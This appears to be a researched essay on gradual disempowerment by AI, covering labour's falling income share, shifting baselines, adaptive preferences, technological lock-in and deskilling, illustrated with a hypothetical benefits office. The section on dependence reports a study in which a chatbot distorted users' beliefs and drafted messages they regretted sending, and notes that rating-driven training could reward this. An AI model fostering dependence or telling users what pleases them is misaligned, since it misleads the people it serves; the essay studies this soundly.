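### Pay below half of national income

Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026). That put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since 1929, when the records begin. Gross domestic income is everything people and firms earn from production in the country, including profits, rent and interest, plus taxes on production and an allowance for equipment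 wearing out.

The decline in labor's share of income is easy to detect, but much of it happened before modern AI. The share fell from about 58% around 1970 to about 53% in the early 2010s. Economists have blamed weaker unions, competition from imports, rising income from housing and the growth of a few very profitable companies.

AI could also lower labour's share of income without replacing workers. Chipmakers' profits count as income but not as pay, and so does the allowance for depreciation of data-centre equipment, which loses value quickly. Lichtenberg puts American investment in AI hardware at $697 billion above its 2022 level. To distinguish the effects of this building boom from those of replacing workers, researchers would need to know whether pay is falling as a share of income inside the firms that use AI, or whether industries that employ few people are growing faster.

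Differences in definition can also mislead. Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of the US economy as stable at around 60% for over a century, but they use a broader measure that also counts what self-employed people earn from their work. Comparing their figure with the 49.6% would wrongly suggest that labour's share had collapsed.

### Teenagers and social media

The dispute over social media suggests how long it can take to trace a harm to its cause. In a national survey of American high-school students, the share of girls reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021. The psychologist Jean Twenge blamed smartphones and social media in a widely read 2017 article. Two years later, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and concluded that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation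 in their well-being. Twenge and Jonathan Haidt replied that averaging over all screens and both sexes hid a stronger association between social media and depression in girls.

Some of the best causal evidence on the effects of social media exists because Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared colleges that had it with colleges that did not have it yet, and reported in 2022 that its arrival had worsened students' mental health. But those students were adults using a simple website. By the time people began to worry about thirteen-year-olds with smartphones, hardly any group of teenagers without smartphones was left for comparison.

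Researchers can pay individuals to stop using an app, but this only tests what happens when one person leaves while everyone else stays. A teenager who does so may just feel left out, and researchers can't learn from this what a whole school would be like without the app. The companies held the most detailed data. In 2021, the public learned through a leak that Facebook's own researchers believed Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls.

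A committee of the US National Academies concluded in December 2023 that research had not shown that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Australia nevertheless barred under-16s from holding accounts on major platforms from December 2025. Governments can act on suspicion, and sometimes they should, since waiting for proof can also do harm. But they may choose a remedy for the wrong cause, and the industry can go on contesting the evidence.

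Gradual disempowerment would be even harder to trace to a cause. In the social media case, researchers at least agree on the outcome they want to explain and have decades of surveys that measure it.

### Growth that hides a loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues describe a condition they call relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy, or even get richer, while their share of economic influence shrinks. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 300 and household spending grows from 70 to 105. Households can buy 50% more than before, but their spending has fallen from 70% of the economy to 35%. Companies that once had to please customers now earn most of their money elsewhere, perhaps by supplying other companies' AI systems. A government that tracked only growth and living standards would miss this loss of influence.

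One could reasonably prefer 105 to 70, but a falling share could still lead to harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives one reason, which is that AI systems could compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities expensive even as total output rises. A falling share would then be an early sign of real poverty. This shows only that growth could hide such a loss, and the paper's argument gives no evidence that growth is hiding one now.

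Labour's share of income is the obvious indicator, and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes the data for it every quarter. But it measures income and only indirectly reflects influence. If workers owned the machines through their pension funds, the share could fall a long way without making them poorer, although they could no longer gain much by striking. Household spending as a share of the economy, also available quarterly, is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

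A more direct indicator is the share of decisions that a person reviews. No national statistical office appears to publish this figure. The European Union collects partial data for social media, where platforms must file their reasons for removing content in a public database and state whether the decision was automated. Britain and the Netherlands keep registers of algorithms in government, but these describe systems and do not count decisions. A count could also be misleading, because a caseworker who signs 300 letters a day would be recorded as reviewing all of them, even if she barely read them. Better measures would be how often reviewers overrule the software and how many errors they catch when an auditor plants some.

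The ability to operate without AI is probably the most important of these indicators for correction and the least measured. Hospitals rehearse computer failures, and since January 2025 EU law has required banks to test their plans for losing critical systems. These exercises mainly test whether an organisation can get through an interruption, not whether its staff could do the work themselves for a year. The benefits office could test this cheaply by giving its caseworkers fifty old claims every spring, with the software off, and recording their errors and times. Nobody appears to collect such results across a whole profession or country.

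Private organisations have filled some of the gaps. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks employment by age and exposure to AI, but it relies on records that ADP owns and could withdraw. In *AI & Jobs*, the advocacy group TechEquity reviews 28 widely cited publications and objects that some rely entirely on data from AI companies. Regulators could require companies to share such records, and AI may make them cheaper to analyse.

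### Which harms appear early

People are likely to notice a harm early if it happens abruptly, its victims know about it, and someone already records the relevant number. Mass layoffs meet all three conditions, as would a sudden jump in wrongful refusals that claimants could appeal. Reduced hiring is less visible because the people who miss out cannot tell which jobs would have existed. It took nearly three years to detect, and there is still no agreement on its cause.

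People will probably notice lost skill and lost influence last, because neither produces an event to report. Complaints are a poor substitute for measurement, because users can approve of conversations that weaken their judgement. Output may even rise while skill and influence decline. The missing measurements are fairly cheap, but they have to start early. If the benefits office first tests its caseworkers in the eighth year, it will have no record of what they could do before the software arrived.

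## Would people get used to the change and stop wanting to reverse it?

Kasirzadeh describes accumulative risk using the story of a frog that boils to death because it never notices the water slowly heating, as Jedlička notes in *Why do we need social singularity?*. If people respond to gradual change like this frog, even good measurements of AI's effects might not lead to correction, because few people would want to go back.

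### What happened to the frogs

German physiologists ran the experiment in the nineteenth century. In 1869 Friedrich Goltz heated water by almost 4 °C a minute. A frog whose brain he had removed stayed in, but an intact frog tried to get out when the water reached 25 °C. A. Heinzmann (1872) and Carl Fratscher (1875) heated the water far more slowly and reported that normal frogs stayed in. In one of Fratscher's trials the water took more than two hours to warm from 20 °C to 38 °C, and the frog eventually stopped breathing.

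Modern biologists mostly reject the story. Frogs control their body temperature by moving, and the zoologist Victor Hutchison described how they grow more active as water warms by about 1 °C a minute, then jump out if they can. In 2018, researchers in São Paulo heated bullfrogs in a dry container. All 15 well-hydrated frogs left, at about the same body temperature however fast the container warmed, while 8 of 15 severely dehydrated frogs stayed and died. These tests all heated the frogs faster than Fratscher did, so they don't strictly refute him. Either way, experiments on frogs aren't evidence about whether voters would pay to bring back human caseworkers.

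### Shifting baselines

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a human version of the problem in 1995. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks it found at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts with fewer fish and a lower standard. With a shifting baseline like this, people's idea of what is normal moves with a slow change, so they do not feel the change as a loss. This can happen even if nobody forgets anything. For example, a caseworker who joins the benefits office in its ninth year of automation has never seen a colleague decide a claim unaided.

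Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies of how people of different ages perceive their environment. Of the 64 measures that showed a clear direction, 55 found that older people had the higher baseline. The review counted only the direction of each result, not its size. All the studies questioned people at a single point in time, so some older people may have remembered the past as better than it was. Soga and Gaston doubt that this explains much, because nearly all the studies came from places where the environment really was getting worse.

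Baselines do not always shift. *Shifted baselines and the policy placebo effect in conservation* (Lovell, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) describes how fishers in Curaçao and Bonaire passed down stories of past catches and kept their old standard. Scuba divers on the same islands had not heard the stories and thought the reefs were healthier than they were. A profession could preserve its baseline in the same way, by teaching recruits how their predecessors worked. People claiming benefits would find this harder, since most of them deal with a benefits office only occasionally and never meet one another.

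People who no longer compare the present with how things used to be may also be less willing to pay for repairs. In *Shifted Baselines Reduce Willingness to Pay for Conservation*, McClenachan, Matsuura and colleagues (2018) asked 422 residents of Okinawa to choose between futures with and without protected coral reefs, at various prices. Residents who had noticed the reefs declining over the previous ten years would pay about $257 a year for a protected area, compared with about $103 among the rest. Noticing the decline may not have caused this difference, because people who already love reefs probably watch them more closely. The payments were also hypothetical.

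### How soon unusual weather becomes normal

People can also come to see changed conditions as normal within a few years. For *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues collected 2.18 billion tweets posted from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the tweets about weather in each county each week, then compared the counts with that week's temperature and with the county's temperatures in earlier years. People posted more about the weather when cold weather was unusually cold, or when hot, humid weather was unusually hot. This effect disappeared after about five years of the same unusual temperatures. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years before.

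The researchers then tested whether people had adapted or had only stopped commenting. They measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather and found that extreme temperatures still worsened people's mood after five to ten years of exposure. People had stopped remarking on conditions that still made them unhappy. If the same happens with AI, people may still want relief, but politicians will hear fewer complaints and have less reason to act.

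The comparison has limits. Unlike the weather, AI is often something people choose because it helps them, so some of what looks like resignation to it would be real satisfaction. Moore and colleagues studied average temperatures and suspect that people are slower to get used to storms and floods. A scandal over wrongful refusals might likewise stay in people's minds. The study also did not show that people who tweet less about the weather want less done about the climate.

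A baseline that trails a few years behind events has an odd consequence. If something changes steadily, and people compare it with how it was a fixed number of years earlier, then

perceived change ≈ change per year × lag in years.

Suppose the benefits office hands another 2% of its decisions to software each year, and people compare the present with four years earlier. After thirty years the software will make 60% of the decisions, but the change will seem like only 8 percentage points. At 15% a year, the change will seem like 60 points by the fourth year, and people will probably notice. Fast adoption leaves less time for correction but also makes the change harder to get used to. The four-year lag is a rough figure based on the weather study and could be quite different for AI.

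### Making a gradual change look sudden

The way researchers present a slow change affects how serious it seems. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 799 people learned about a fictional town with cold winters. Some saw a graph of its average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. Others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the graphs so that their trends were equally strong. On a scale of 1 to 10, people who saw the temperatures rated the impact of climate change at 6.6 on average, and people who saw the lake record rated it at 7.5. The gap was similar with data from real lakes.

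Another experiment with 398 people suggested a reason. The trends were gradual, but 73% of those who saw the lake record thought there had been a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. People who perceived a shift also rated the impact higher.

For AI, a yes-or-no record might show, for each year, whether the benefits office could clear a week's claims with the software off. Such a record would probably alarm people more than a graph of slowly rising error rates. It could also mislead them, because they may see a sudden break in a gradual trend and blame whatever happened that year, such as a new minister or a new version of the software. The experiments measured only first impressions of a graph, so they do not show whether people would still be concerned a year later or would spend money on the problem.

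### Wanting only what is available

In the weather study, people still disliked the weather they had stopped talking about. A deeper adjustment would change what people want. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, meaning that it has adjusted its wants to what is available. If a society's only aim is to satisfy people's wants, then keeping the grapes from the fox does no harm. Elster asked why people's wants should guide a society's choices when a lack of options may already have shaped those wants.

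Elster held that the adjustment is unconscious and relieves the discomfort of wanting something unattainable. He objected that such preferences are not autonomous, as Breakey explains in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worried instead that deprived people may say they are content because they have learned to expect little. Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. About 48% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows were generally worse off. Nussbaum described malnourished village women in southern India who had felt no anger about their lack of clean water until a government programme encouraged them to see it as a wrong. Sen and Nussbaum therefore judge how well people live partly by what they are able to do and be,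 whether or not they complain.

Adjusting one's wants is often sensible. A violinist who injures a hand and comes to love teaching has an adaptive preference, and nobody should try to change it. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are fully rational, and that we can tell them from sour grapes by asking how the person herself appraises them.

Suppose that after fifteen years claimants prefer instant automated decisions, and the remaining caseworkers would rather supervise software than judge claims. Whether there is still a harm to correct depends on the standard:

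- By their present wants, there is no harm.
- By the wants of people fifteen years earlier, there may be a serious one. But it is hard to see why an earlier generation's tastes should bind a later one, and those people had also grown used to what they had.
- By Sen and Nussbaum's standard, there is a harm if claimants can no longer do something important, such as get a mistake put right. This can identify a loss that nobody feels, but someone has to decide which abilities matter, possibly against the wishes of the people concerned.
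- By the claimants' own considered judgement, the answer is open. They would need to know what they had given up, and a claimant who has never met a caseworker can hardly know that.

The fox also differs from most users of AI because it could never reach the grapes. People who choose a chatbot while good human help is still available simply prefer it, and their choice starts to resemble the fox's only once that help is gone.

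Elster's distinction between adapting and learning suggests a test. Someone who tries city life and learns that it suits them should still prefer it after moving back to the country. If their preference changes with every move, it was probably an adaptation. The benefits office could give a few hundred randomly chosen claimants a human assessor, then ask which they would choose next time. If most wanted the software back, it would be hard to argue that they had lost anything. If most wanted to keep the assessor, they had probably been content with the software only because they had no choice. The office can run this test only while it still has assessors, which is a reason to keep some whichever standard is right.

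### Dependence that users rate highly

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether people like relying on AI. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. To protect privacy, a language model rated the conversations on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a test, its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly lenient standard on such a short scale.

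Conversations with severe potential to distort a user's beliefs made up only 0.076% of the total, or about one in 1,300, and severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. At 100 million conversations a day, though, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. The rate including moderate cases was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle but below 1% in those about software. In some conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages with instructions on when to send them, and users came back for the next one.

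These figures measure risk, and the researchers found signs of actual harm less often. In 0.048% of conversations users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had acted on Claude's words against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

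Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal subjects cannot fully explain the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer users have reason to complain about them, so personal conversations make up more of the sample. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not track whether individual users grew more dependent over time.

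Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially harmful conversations more often than to conversations in general. They also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs, but much lower ratings to those in which they had acted on the AI's words and often regretted it. Ratings fell only when users could see a bad result, so they are a poor warning of slow harms, and a company that trained its models to earn high ratings might make the problem worse. The researchers also tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, using 360 prompts written to invite dependence. It neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged answers that fostered dependence.

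### Attachment and reactance

People can resist when a company takes away something they have come to rely on. OpenAI removed GPT-4o with almost no warning on the day it released GPT-5, then restored it after users protested. Some complained that they had lost a tool that suited their work, and others wrote about the model as a lost friend. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had underestimated how much GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people. A devoted minority delayed the model's removal from ChatGPT by six months, until February 2026, when OpenAI said only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

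Reactance, the urge to win back a threatened freedom, might keep people from passively accepting the change. In a 1966 experiment by the psychologist Jack Brehm and colleagues, students rated some records and expected to choose one to keep. When they learned that one was no longer available, they rated it more highly than before.

But people can also react against a correction. After Miami banned phosphate detergents in the early 1970s because they polluted water, Michael Mazis found that women there rated the detergents as more effective than did women in Tampa, where they were still legal. People defend the freedoms they think they have, so claimants may resent losing their caseworker in the first year of automation and, ten years later, resent a reform that makes them wait for one. The GPT-4o protest fits the second case, since users were defending a product that had existed for little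 more than a year.

Reactance also depends on whether people think a restriction can still be stopped. In experiments reported in 2012 by the psychologists Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons, people read about a new restriction, such as a lower speed limit in cities. Those who believed it was certain to take effect viewed it more favourably than a comparison group did, and those who thought it might still fail viewed it less favourably. If this holds for AI, people who keep hearing that its spread is inevitable may persuade themselves to like it.

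### What people say and what they would give up

Americans had not come to like AI by late 2026. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reported that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them.

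Americans' concern about AI has grown along with their use of it. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025, and the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. This is evidence against the idea that people stop objecting to a gradual change as they get used to it, at least over a few years. But the survey questions about concern were about AI in general, which is constantly in the news. People could stay worried about AI while getting used to particular uses of it, such as benefits decisions that no person has read.

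People can express concern in a survey without giving anything up, and they often fail to act on it. In a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker found that students were much more willing to share their friends' email addresses when offered free pizza, even if they had said they cared about privacy. On that evidence, stated concern about AI is a weak guide to what any one person would give up to address it.

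Polls may be a better guide than continued use to what people would accept if everyone had to give up the same thing. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students what it would take for them to leave TikTok for four weeks. Users wanted about $59 on average to leave while other students stayed, but they would have paid about $28 to have everyone at their university leave, including themselves. People who keep using a chatbot may likewise want a rule that limits it for everybody, so their continued use is weak evidence that they have accepted the change. Pollsters could learn more by including a tradeoff in the question, such as whether people would wait an extra six weeks to have a human make a benefits decision.

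## Can a society stop relying on AI once it has come to depend on it?

Suppose a benefits office is in its tenth year of automation. A poll finds that most people would wait six extra weeks for a human decision on their benefits, and the government promises them one. The office could not keep that promise, even though nobody there ever decided to make automation permanent.

### How dependence ratchets

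When the benefits office buys software, its managers compare the price with the wages it will save. They leave out one cost, which is that the purchase makes the software harder to give up, because that cost falls on whoever later wants to give it up. Each step can therefore look cheap while the price of going back keeps rising. Dependence works like a ratchet, which turns easily one way and resists turning the other. Four changes raise the price of going back:

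- Caseworkers lose skill. They still have their jobs, but they rarely decide a claim unaided and get worse at it.
- The office loses staff and the means of training new ones. It stops recruiting juniors, and the local college closes its course for lack of students.
- Engineers redesign other systems around the software. Once forms, records and legal deadlines assume an instant decision, a fully trained caseworker cannot simply take the software's place.
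- Rivals move on. Neighbouring regions have already spent the savings from automation on something else, so a region that goes back alone looks wasteful.

These changes can happen separately. A hospital might make its doctors practise reading scans without AI, but still book more patients than they could handle on their own because it expects AI to read each scan in seconds.

### Collingridge's dilemma

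David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, so much else has adjusted to the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

One of his examples was leaded petrol, which American filling stations began selling in 1923 because it stopped engines from knocking. Carmakers then designed engines that needed it, and refiners built plants to supply it. The United States began phasing it out for road vehicles in the 1970s and finished in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

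Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised decision-makers to assume they would make mistakes, to prefer technologies they could change cheaply, and to search for signs of error. The benefits office could follow this advice by running a small human service alongside the software, but it would pay for that service every year and might never need it.

The dilemma does not always hold, because people sometimes know about a harm early. Public-health scientists warned about leaded petrol in 1925, two years after it went on sale. The industry disputed the danger and sales continued for decades, so lack of knowledge was only part of the problem.

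### How a worse technology can win

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in a 1989 article how a market can settle permanently on the worse of two technologies without anyone making a mistake. His model assumes increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to new adopters as more people adopt it. This can happen because suppliers learn from experience, trained users become easier to find, and other companies make products that work with the technology.

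Suppose benefits offices choose, one after another, between software that replaces caseworkers and software that assists them. The payoffs are

replacing software = 10 + number of earlier adopters

assisting software = 8 + 3 × number of earlier adopters

where each product counts only its own adopters.

| Earlier adopters of the same product | Replacing software | Assisting software |
|---|---|---|
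| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 10 | 20 | 38 |
| 20 | 30 | 68 |

The first office chooses the replacing software because its payoff is 10, compared with 8 for the assisting software. For the next office, the replacing software's payoff is 11, while the assisting software's is still 8 because nobody has adopted it. That office and every later one make the same choice. After twenty adoptions, the next office gets 30, but it would have got 68 if the first twenty had all chosen the assisting software.

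At the start, a government could have prevented this by paying the first office slightly more than 2 to choose the assisting software. The second office would then have chosen it without payment, because it would have been worth 11 to that office, compared with 10 for the replacing software. After twenty offices have chosen the replacing software, the government would have to pay the next eight to choose the assisting software, starting with 22 for the first and falling to 1 for the eighth, for a total of 92. The original twenty offices would still have the replacing software.

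In Arthur's fuller model, adopters have different tastes and arrive in random order. Suppose half the offices gain 4 more from one product, half gain 4 more from the other, and each earlier adopter of a product adds 1 to its value. Offices follow their own tastes until chance puts one product more than 4 adopters ahead. From then on, every office chooses the leader, so the lead can only grow. Arthur proved that one product eventually wins the whole market, but nobody can tell in advance which one.

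The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that real examples of lock-in to an inferior technology are rare. The most famous supposed example is the QWERTY keyboard, which is said to have survived even though August Dvorak's layout was much faster. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they found that the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard came largely from poorly designed tests, some of them linked to Dvorak. In a 1956 government test, typists gained no more from retraining on Dvorak's keyboard than from extra practice on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that the owner of a better technology has a reason to subsidise its first users. In the example, the company selling the assisting software could pay the first office 2 and recover the money from later customers.

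That argument is persuasive when two companies compete, but it is weaker when the alternative to AI is a trained profession, because nobody owns the profession and could profit later from maintaining it now. A society can also become dependent on technology that is better than what it replaced. The software might decide claims better than caseworkers did, but the office would still be in trouble if the software later became harmful and nobody could work without it.

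### Whether people lose skill when they use AI

The most discussed evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. It compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

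This was an observational study, and the patients differed between the two periods. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, pointed out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, reviewed the criticism and added that other measures did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. That objection is only partly convincing, because the average number of adenomas per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportional drop as the headline figure, though the data were too noisy to rule out chance. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

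A newer Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of procedures before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The first and last figures did not differ significantly after adjustment for patients' characteristics. The six experienced doctors' rate stayed between 26.7% and 28.3%.

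The trial had weaknesses too. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so practice may have improved the less experienced doctors' results and hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The two studies also conflict less than they appear to. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma after AI was introduced were between 0.53 and 0.89 times what they had been, allowing for chance. For experienced doctors in Norway, the range was 0.76 to 1.12. The comparison is rough because the studies counted different growths, but both ranges are consistent with a modest decline.

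Evidence that AI interferes with learning a new skill is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned people to use it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 mostly junior software engineers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. On a quiz afterward, the engineers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where the researchers did the study. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Using AI saved about two minutes, but that difference could have been due to chance.

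Quiz scores seemed to depend on how the engineers used the assistant. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, and the four who had it write everything averaged 39%. But these groups were small, and the engineers chose their own approach. They also took the quiz immediately after the task, so it did not measure what they would remember a year later. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, released in 2024. Newer systems can complete whole projects, which might leave a learner with even less to work out.

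A larger experiment found an effect on unaided performance after about 15 minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems with or without a chatbot, then took the chatbot away without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, with 585 people in the final analysis, those who had used AI solved 71% of the last three problems, while the others solved 77%. Participants earned the same regardless of their scores, so some of the gap may reflect annoyance or lost motivation. In the logic puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Cheaper AI could therefore deepen dependence even if it were no more capable.

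Evidence from older technologies is only partly reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that students who used calculators became better at mathematics. But research on airline pilots finds that those who rely on automation mostly keep the ability to handle the controls while getting worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Caseworkers would need the same kind of judgement to notice that software was refusing the wrong people.

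Together, the studies suggest that AI threatens the next generation's skills more than those of today's experts. According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, the loss of a skill someone once had is the most visible kind of skill loss and in principle the simplest to repair, by restoring practice. Juniors who never learned the work have no earlier skill to recover. The benefits office might therefore seem safe for years, until its older caseworkers retired.

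### Deciding not to train anyone

Skills can also disappear before AI is able to replace them, because firms and individuals stop investing in training for work they expect machines to take over. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Fewer people then learn the work, which increases the need to automate it and helps make the expectation come true.

Deciding not to train for a job that AI may replace can be sensible for each person. Suppose a course for benefits assessors costs a student 60,000 in fees and lost wages, and would raise her later earnings by 150,000 if the job survives. The course is worth taking only if she thinks the job has more than a 40% chance of surviving. If she and most other students put the chance at 30%, they study something else and the college closes the course, even if the software expected to replace assessors turns out to be useless.

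In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. American hospitals kept training them, and in 2025 they were still short of radiologists despite offering a record number of training places. Training takes about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, they would have had no newly trained radiologists from about 2021. New recruits would have needed another five years to fill the gap.

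Hiring of young Americans into jobs exposed to AI has fallen, as it would if anticipatory disinvestment had begun. But the payroll records do not show whether AI was already doing junior employees' work or managers merely expected it to.

### What dependence looks like in 2026

According to Anthropic's stock-market filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). Competition is one reason the company would find it hard to stop relying on Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI.

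The share of code that a machine writes is a poor measure of dependence by itself. For decades, programs called compilers have translated code into nearly all the instructions that processors run, and hardly anyone wants to write those instructions by hand again. But programmers can usually rely on a compiler to preserve the meaning of their code, whereas an AI system can misunderstand the task. A better measure would be whether Anthropic's engineers could find a serious fault in the code without Claude, and how long it would take them. The experiment by Shen and Tamkin gives some reason to worry, since the ability to find errors suffered most.

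A society can also come to depend on a particular supplier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, examined American companies' use of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The companies chose them because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American systems. The committees' Republican chairmen warned that the country was repeating its experience with Chinese telecoms equipment, where removal "takes years and costs American taxpayers billions of dollars". *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported this as a forecast for the models too, but the chairmen wrote only that replacing the models can take months of work.

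Finding the models may be harder than replacing them. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product, and its customers may never learn where it came from. Even so, changing suppliers is easier than ending reliance on AI. A company that swaps a Chinese model for an American one depends on AI as much as before. If the benefits office switched suppliers, it would still need someone to teach its staff how to judge a claim before it could stop using AI.

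### What deliberate reversals have cost

The removal of equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from American phone networks shows roughly what it costs to replace entrenched technology. The House Intelligence Committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Again, officials identified the harm they feared early, contrary to Collingridge's dilemma. Congress ordered the removal in 2020 and initially provided $1.9 billion. Carriers' approved costs came to about $5 billion, and Congress did not supply the rest until December 2024.

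Britain set a longer timetable from the start. In July 2020 the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers expected the restrictions on Huawei to cost up to £2 billion and delay the 5G network by two to three years. Both countries could do this because Ericsson, Nokia and others sold equipment that did the same job and engineers could locate every mast.

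A lost skill can be much easier to recover if someone has preserved it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to make the skill obsolete. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites. The textbooks were still accurate, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject.

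The American nuclear weapons programme lost the ability to make Fogbank, a secret material used in some of its warheads. Production ended in 1989. When engineers needed more to refurbish the warheads about a decade later, they found that the programme had kept few records and that almost all the experts had retired or left. Government auditors reported in 2009 that solving the production problems had cost about $69 million and that the first refurbished warhead was a year late. Engineers eventually discovered that the old process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which modern purification removed. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even a complete record of what they knew would not have explained its role.

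The engineers who reproduced Fogbank had only one material to recreate, samples to test, and a budget that few public services could match. A benefits office that had lost its expertise would have old files, but they might record decisions without the reasons.

### Where going back may be impossible

Some dependence may become impossible to undo because the work has grown beyond what people could take back. Suppose the benefits office has two million claims. Caseworkers used to review each claim once a year. At 20 minutes a claim, this took about 380 caseworkers, each working seven hours a day for 250 days. The software rechecks every claim every day. Doing that by hand would take about 95,000 caseworkers, more than any government would hire.

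The office could still return to yearly reviews, but by then parliament may have passed laws that assume daily ones, and claimants may expect their payments to change as soon as their working hours do. Going back would mean ending that service as well as the use of AI. Software written by AI could cause the same problem if it grew too large and intricate for human engineers to maintain at any price. They would then have to replace it with something simpler that did less.

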